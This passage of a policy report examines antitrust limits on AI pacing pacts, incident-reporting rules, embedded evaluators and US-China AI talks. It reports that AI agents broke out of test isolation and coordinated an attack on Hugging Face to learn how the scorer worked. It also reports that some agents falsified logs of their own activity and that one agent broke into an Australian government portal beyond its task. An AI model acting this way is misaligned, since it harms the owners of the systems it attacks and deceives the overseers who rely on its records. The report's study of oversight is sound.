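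Legal risk can change the game the companies are playing. In the stag hunt described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each company, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint alone 0. Suppose that holding back under an agreement carries an expected legal cost of c, so that mutual restraint is worth 3 − c. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects p(3 − c) from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so it does better by holding back only if p is above 1/(2 − c).

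With no legal cost, the company needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back. With a cost of half a point, it needs to be 67 percent confident. With a cost of one point, racing is at least as good even if the rival is certain to hold back. Slightly above one point, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the companies' view of the danger has not changed. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why permission to cooperate could matter even to companies that already trust each other.

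### How a pact on pace differs from a safety standard

Companies can cooperate on safety without limiting how fast any of them develops AI. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

Companies can tell each other how a model escaped a test environment without agreeing to produce less. A shared safety standard restricts them more, because a model must pass certain tests before release, but each company can still develop models as fast as it can make them pass. An agreement to slow development would restrict even a company whose models could pass every test.

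The boundaries are blurry. A standard that no current model can meet in effect limits the pace of development, and one that only a rich company can afford to meet keeps out newcomers. Sharing findings becomes legally riskier if companies also exchange training plans or release dates, because competitors can use those to coordinate how fast they develop models.

In the best-developed proposal for a pause, by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead ranks several versions of the scheme by legal risk, and the table lists them alongside milder kinds of cooperation.

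| Arrangement | What competitors agree to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses by its own decision | Nothing | Little |
| Companies exchange safety findings | To share information | Usually modest, but higher if they share release plans |
| Companies adopt a common safety standard | To pass certain tests | Usually a matter for the rule of reason, but higher if the standard shuts out rivals |
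| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Nothing directly, but one company's failed test stops another's work | Intermediate |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement | To stop developing and releasing certain models | Highest, possibly illegal per se |

The versions of a joint slowdown with the least legal risk are also the least likely to work. Felstead observes that features such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also prove in court that an agreement existed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can last only if rivals find out quickly when a company speeds up. The quickest way to tell them is to share information about unreleased AI models, which antitrust lawyers would normally advise against.

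Using an auditor looks like the best compromise. The auditor could see each company's training plans and tell the others only whether that company had kept to the agreed limits. The companies would exchange less sensitive information, but the main problem would remain, because each would still be restraining its output on the understanding that its rivals were doing the same.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

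Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies breached Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). They seek to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction.

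The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, as TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reported, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of press reports and the executives' public statements. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", in which Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' endorsements were the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane confirmed the talks the day after that. Stan explains that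 the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence that they intended to coordinate.

Amodei also wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In a race model, the whole attraction of a joint limit is that no company falls behind. But a judge used to price-fixing cases may read the passage as describing competitors who are protecting their positions from each other.

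The weakest part of the case may be the claim that there was an agreement. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Hassabis's remark that the details needed working through suggests that there were not yet any terms to agree on. The most specific joint promise was to admit evaluators, which takes nothing away from subscribers. The plaintiffs would also have to show that, only days after the alleged deal, they were receiving a worse product than they would have without it. The complaint contains no internal messages about release dates or training plans, which could make the case much stronger.

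No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case may affect what executives say about pacing, because they now know that lawyers can quote their public statements in court. A statement about slowing down is legally safer if it is vague and doesn't mention rivals, but to reassure rivals it has to be specific about what the company expects of them. An injunction could hurt coordination more than an award of damages, since it might forbid the companies to coordinate on speed at all.

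### Waivers, guidance and review letters

"Waiver" can mean several things, the strongest of which is an exemption passed by Congress. Such an exemption could protect companies against private lawsuits as well as federal prosecution. An agency can promise not to bring a case itself, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

Amodei also limited his request to permission for certain safety discussions between competitors, which governments would not have to join, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. That permission would not let companies agree on how fast to develop AI, so his second step, which includes limits on the rate of progress, would need either a wider exemption or a law that set the limits. Others understood the industry to be asking for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*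 describes companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But in September the subscribers wrote that Congress had enacted no exemption and that no agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

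The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, could take the milder step of publishing guidance on how they would judge safety cooperation. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that the agencies announce they will analyse good-faith safety research under the rule of reason rather than condemn it per se. By June, the agencies had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents had asked for protection for AI safety work. Guidance covers the whole industry and is easy to revise, but it doesn't bind courts.

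In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan they have fully described to it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A letter would suit the auditor scheme because much depends on details such as what the auditor passes on and who decides that a pause is over. It would not stop a private lawsuit, though a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

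Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred these milder tools. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. "No exemption is needed but guidance would be welcome and useful," one replied. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Several doubted that Congress could write a sensible exemption. The Chamber chose the specialists and quotes them without names, so their answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

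The specialists disagreed about how to treat safety under existing law. Some thought the rule of reason could be used to distinguish real safety cooperation from a disguised cartel. One objected that agencies and courts would then have to weigh lost competition against benefits unrelated to competition, which the engineers' case may not allow. That specialist preferred guidance, partly because agencies can withdraw it when it becomes outdated. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because the developers had shown that they do not act on incentives to keep it safe.

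Direct regulation would also solve the legal problem most completely. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, those who stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with each other. In June he saw no sign of such a law coming soon, but by late November the three frontier AI bills were before Congress.

Altman held that safety work could begin without any of these tools. He was right about much of what the companies have discussed, since a company can bring in evaluators, strengthen its own tests and delay its own models whenever it likes. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But a binding limit on speed is the part of the plan that is hardest for a company to achieve alone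 and that most needs legal protection.

Companies that sell their models in Europe would need a legal basis there as well as American permission. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, and Constantin reports that the only soft protection it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

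On the day of Amodei's first essay, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Like other critics, Sacks also warned that foreign rivals would catch up.

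Sacks's test has one advantage, which is that a company can slow down alone without breaking competition law. But refusing to do so would not prove bad faith, because a company in a stag hunt can want joint restraint and still be unwilling to move first. Anthropic made this argument in June, when it said, as quoted by Felstead, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. A better test of sincerity would be whether a company accepts a specific limit that takes effect only when its rivals accept it too.

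Officials were also suspicious. In September, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect established companies from newcomers. Ferguson has a point, because a law that limited speed would make an exemption unnecessary. The companies can reply that a law may take years to pass and that they want to start sooner, but this would justify only a temporary exemption that ends when a law takes effect.

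In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they don't oppose safety talks as such, and they offer a way to structure them until the US government takes the lead. Their view is closer to that of the Chamber's specialists than their harsh language suggests.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks the government should not simply require everyone to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

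Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who lacks that backing and earns a fifth of what the developer's employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

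Part of this criticism is weaker than it looks, because Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and his November principles would write that requirement into law. It is still unclear who would pay the evaluators, and if the companies do, a legal requirement alone would not make them independent.

The November essay also responds more directly to the charge of regulatory capture. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. However, what Anthropic lobbies for once Congress starts to amend a bill will be better evidence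 than positions in an essay.

Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the industry towards better safety practices, and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, but thinks the practices Anthropic sets as an example are still far from adequate, so spreading them is not worth speeding up the race.

Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends partly on what it limits. Suppose a leader has a capability of 10 and gains 1 point a year, while a follower has 8 and gains 2 because it is easier to follow than to lead. The follower catches up in two years. If a pact limits both to gaining half a point a year, the gap stays at 2 while the pact lasts, which benefits the leader even though it must slow down too. Now suppose the pact instead sets a ceiling on capability that starts at 10 and rises by half a point a year. The leader slows just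 as much, but the follower can keep gaining 2 points a year until it reaches the ceiling after 16 months. A ceiling would therefore be easier to defend against the charge that it protects the leader from competition, but it would also bring more companies to the most dangerous level of capability.

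## What companies tell governments and outside evaluators

A limit on how capable AI models may be, or how fast they may improve, works only if someone outside the company can tell how capable they are. Outsiders now mostly learn this when a company decides to tell them. In 2026, OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about a discovery in cryptography months before the public heard of it. Anthropic let an outside group measure how fast its models were improving, but held back most of the evidence.

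### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI recorded the breach only after a later review of billions of agent runs, and it told the government that it had found no sign of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a day-by-day account based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

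The July attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff wrote with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

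| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody |
| 8–13 July | Agents organise and attack Hugging Face | The FBI, then OpenAI |
| 24 July | Australia's cyber agency publishes a notice about the Hugging Face attack | The Australian public |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood start work at OpenAI | Outside investigators |
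| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish reports on Hugging Face | The public, in more detail |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody until the next afternoon |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | Its own security staff |
| 19 September | News of the breach reaches the prime minister's office | Senior government |
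| 24 September | The prime minister's account of the breach becomes news in Australia | The public |

News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to send an email about it, and the news then spent nine days inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29-day delay. The first delay depended on how well OpenAI was monitoring its own agents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disclosure lag hides a company's progress from its rivals but never from the company itself, so the model doesn't cover the time before OpenAI knew about the breach.

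Some of the delay in the last nine days was also avoidable. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. Agreeing on a named contact in advance would have taken very little effort. Once senior officials knew, their staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at first that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed". He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. The Australian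 Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published its notice about the Hugging Face attack almost seven weeks before OpenAI's email. Australia was therefore warning its citizens about OpenAI's agents without knowing that one had already been inside a government system.

OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face incident, although it still controlled much of what outsiders could examine. It chose the dates the investigators could cover, and its own response and a later compromise of its infrastructure were out of scope. In July, METR had said that an investigation of this kind needs complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI supplied over a thousand transcripts and extended the visit from two days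 to six when the investigators found gaps, but they could not query the model involved (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). When the reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

### Reporting duties and the Frontier Model Forum

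California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both require frontier developers to report serious incidents. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. Specific deadlines are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
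|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | Death or injury from tampering with model weights, from their theft or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority |
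| SB 53, internal use | Assessments of catastrophic risk from a large developer's own use of its models | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | As above |
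| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |

The EU deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. If these rules had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, the five-day limit would have expired on 17 August and the 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September. SB 53 probably did not apply, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. It is also doubtful that the EU rules cover an internal model that broke into an Australian system. Even a report filed on time would have gone to California or Brussels, because neither law requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered.

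It is harder to judge whether the Hugging Face attack was a reportable incident under SB 53. METR found that some agents tried to falsify the records of their own activity, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. The law makes an exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exception may not apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company therefore makes the first judgement about whether its own accident counts, and it has an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

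Most of the triggers also require actual harm, so a company may not have to report a near miss. This gap is serious because people learned more about the danger from the near misses of 2026 than the small amount of damage would suggest. The quarterly summaries under SB 53 come closer to covering internal agents, but they describe a company's risk assessments rather than particular events.

Developers learn little about their rivals from either law. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of them without company names. A developer can learn something about a hazard from reading that a competitor lost control of a model, but it can't tell which competitor was involved.

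Companies have a separate arrangement for warning each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is voluntary, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed it.

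The Forum's agreement might help with accidents like those of 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, misconfigured test environments led to the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. An early warning from the first company to find such a fault could have led the others to check their own tests. Whether any warning went through the Forum is not public. The agreement doesn't cover how fast each member is developing AI, which a rival would need to know to keep to a pact on the pace of development.

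### The cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December, saying they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government. The dates would also have given researchers a rare public measurement of a disclosure lag.

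In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, began privately briefing two US government bodies in the summer. These were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI. By his account, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

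The case for secrecy is strong here. Anyone who knew the methods could attack systems that still use the old cryptography, and replacing it is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their own switch to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Defenders don't need the methods. A bank can move to post-quantum cryptography, which the companies say does not share these weaknesses, without knowing how an attack on its current system would work. For some other secrets that developers keep, a warning would not be useful without the dangerous details.

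The government and the companies handled the warning about the encryption flaws badly. On 2 December, three federal bodies including the NSA said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, and that bitcoin's owners still can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind their coins. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and companies coordinated their statements.

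The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei reports a similar request from the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026). The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

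Whether a pause would help depends on how an adversary would get the same results. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and a pause would leave less to steal. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right about this case, a pause mainly delays defenders. Theft and independent discovery are both possible, and which is more likely depends on how well the companies guard their findings and how far behind foreign developers are.

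If the reports are accurate, several developers faced a pause on the same line of research at the same time, without a pact. A government that hears from each developer can judge who is ahead and ask all of them to stop, without the developers having to share sensitive plans or make agreements with each other. But if the request is confidential, a company that stops has to guess whether its rivals have stopped too, unless officials tell it what the others are doing.

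VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. Secret oversight may well make individual models safer, but it can't reassure a foreign government that doesn't know it exists.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

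Between 12 August and 29 October, METR worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for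 perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

That range would make any agreement on pace hard to verify. Suppose Anthropic had promised to improve its models no faster than 1.5 times the old rate. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had kept the promise. Better access would not necessarily help, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what it meant.

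According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

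Anthropic said that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since teaching every rival how to speed up its research would defeat the purpose of pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. A government office or a second evaluator could read the full version and say whether the redactions were justified, without giving rivals the details.

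METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave a central estimate of just below two for the speed-up from AI. The public could not have found this out. The published version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

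Anthropic uses the speed of its research as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR was working as an embedded evaluator. The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model, and evaluators cannot test those by querying the model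 from outside.

Giving outside evaluators access inside AI companies is a very new practice. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. They recommend access to systems, staff and documents together, so that evaluators can check policy documents against how the system behaves and what employees say about it.

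Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. The team's six members received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

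OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each for a limited task. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks their restricted access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. That criticism seems fair, since an assessor who can examine only agreed topics is less likely to find a problem that nobody expected.

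The terms of publication differ too. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something is missing, but a company could still withhold a great deal without breaking the rules.

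Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess. METR takes no payment from developers for assessing them, but it does accept free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. METR can afford to refuse payment because, by its own account, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Smaller groups without such donors may find it harder to refuse a developer's money.

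Evaluators can depend on companies for more than money. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it relies on good relationships with companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. This affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

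Some parts of bank supervision, which Amodei cited as a precedent, would be easy to copy. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to the systems of the bank they are inspecting. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules to stop evaluators from taking an AI company's secrets to a competitor, and note that the company's ordinary employees may be free to join a competitor directly.

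The government backing that Karpf pointed to is the harder part to copy. It lets bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential and still get a bank to change. Without it, an embedded evaluator's main power is to publish, and every redaction weakens that power. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and eventually to a government body. If an official there could act on those problems, evaluators could safely keep more technical evidence secret.

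Inside access also creates security risks, because attackers can target evaluators to get the developer's secrets. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises and machines reduces this risk, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer it to sending material to evaluators.

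Developers also have legal worries. A court can force a company to hand over what an investigator wrote, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Charnock and colleagues warn that while hosting evaluators remains voluntary, a well-intentioned company that hosts them takes on legal and reputational risks that a company without evaluators avoids. As a result, some companies will probably allow evaluators less access or not host them at all. Amodei's proposal to make embedded evaluators compulsory would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

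## The United States and China: the AI incident channel of 2026

No law binds both American and Chinese AI developers, so any restraint they share has to come through their governments. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November and to set up an incident channel for warning each other about AI accidents or misbehaviour. The agreement does not limit how fast either country develops AI. At best, it would make each side less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

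### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine. They did not define human control, so it is unclear whether an officer with three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would count as being in control. Still, the agreement showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI while they were in a dispute over chips.

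Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. These would be the first AI talks between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about the United States in the same way, so even governments that distrust each other have a reason to attend.

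### What the two governments agreed in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed the alert mechanism, and Greer said that export controls on advanced chips were not part of the AI talks, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Leaving out chip controls probably made an agreement easier, but it also meant that the talks did not cover the main tool the United States uses to slow Chinese AI.

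Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published a list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China wrote "in November 2026".

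The two governments also use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI". The difference is harmless, but it suggests that the governments had not worked out the wording together in much detail.

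Neither passage defines an incident, names the office that would send or receive a warning, or sets a deadline. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that China had not said who would answer on its side, and that the governments had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious. If each government decides alone, the United States could demand explanations for events that China considers trivial, or vice versa.

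In September, Bessent suggested some risks the two sides might define together, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Those categories would cover something like the Hugging Face attack, but would not obviously cover the mistake that, in Huxiu's view, led to the channel.

By that account, which relies on CNN's reporting, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

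Huxiu infers the connection because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has confirmed the connection, and the May agreement to hold talks came before the story. Still, the case is a useful test for any definition of an AI incident. People trusted a wrong answer and nearly caused a confrontation, even though no model escaped and nobody attacked anyone. The United States would have had no reason to use a channel limited to runaway agents.

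### What the November round produced

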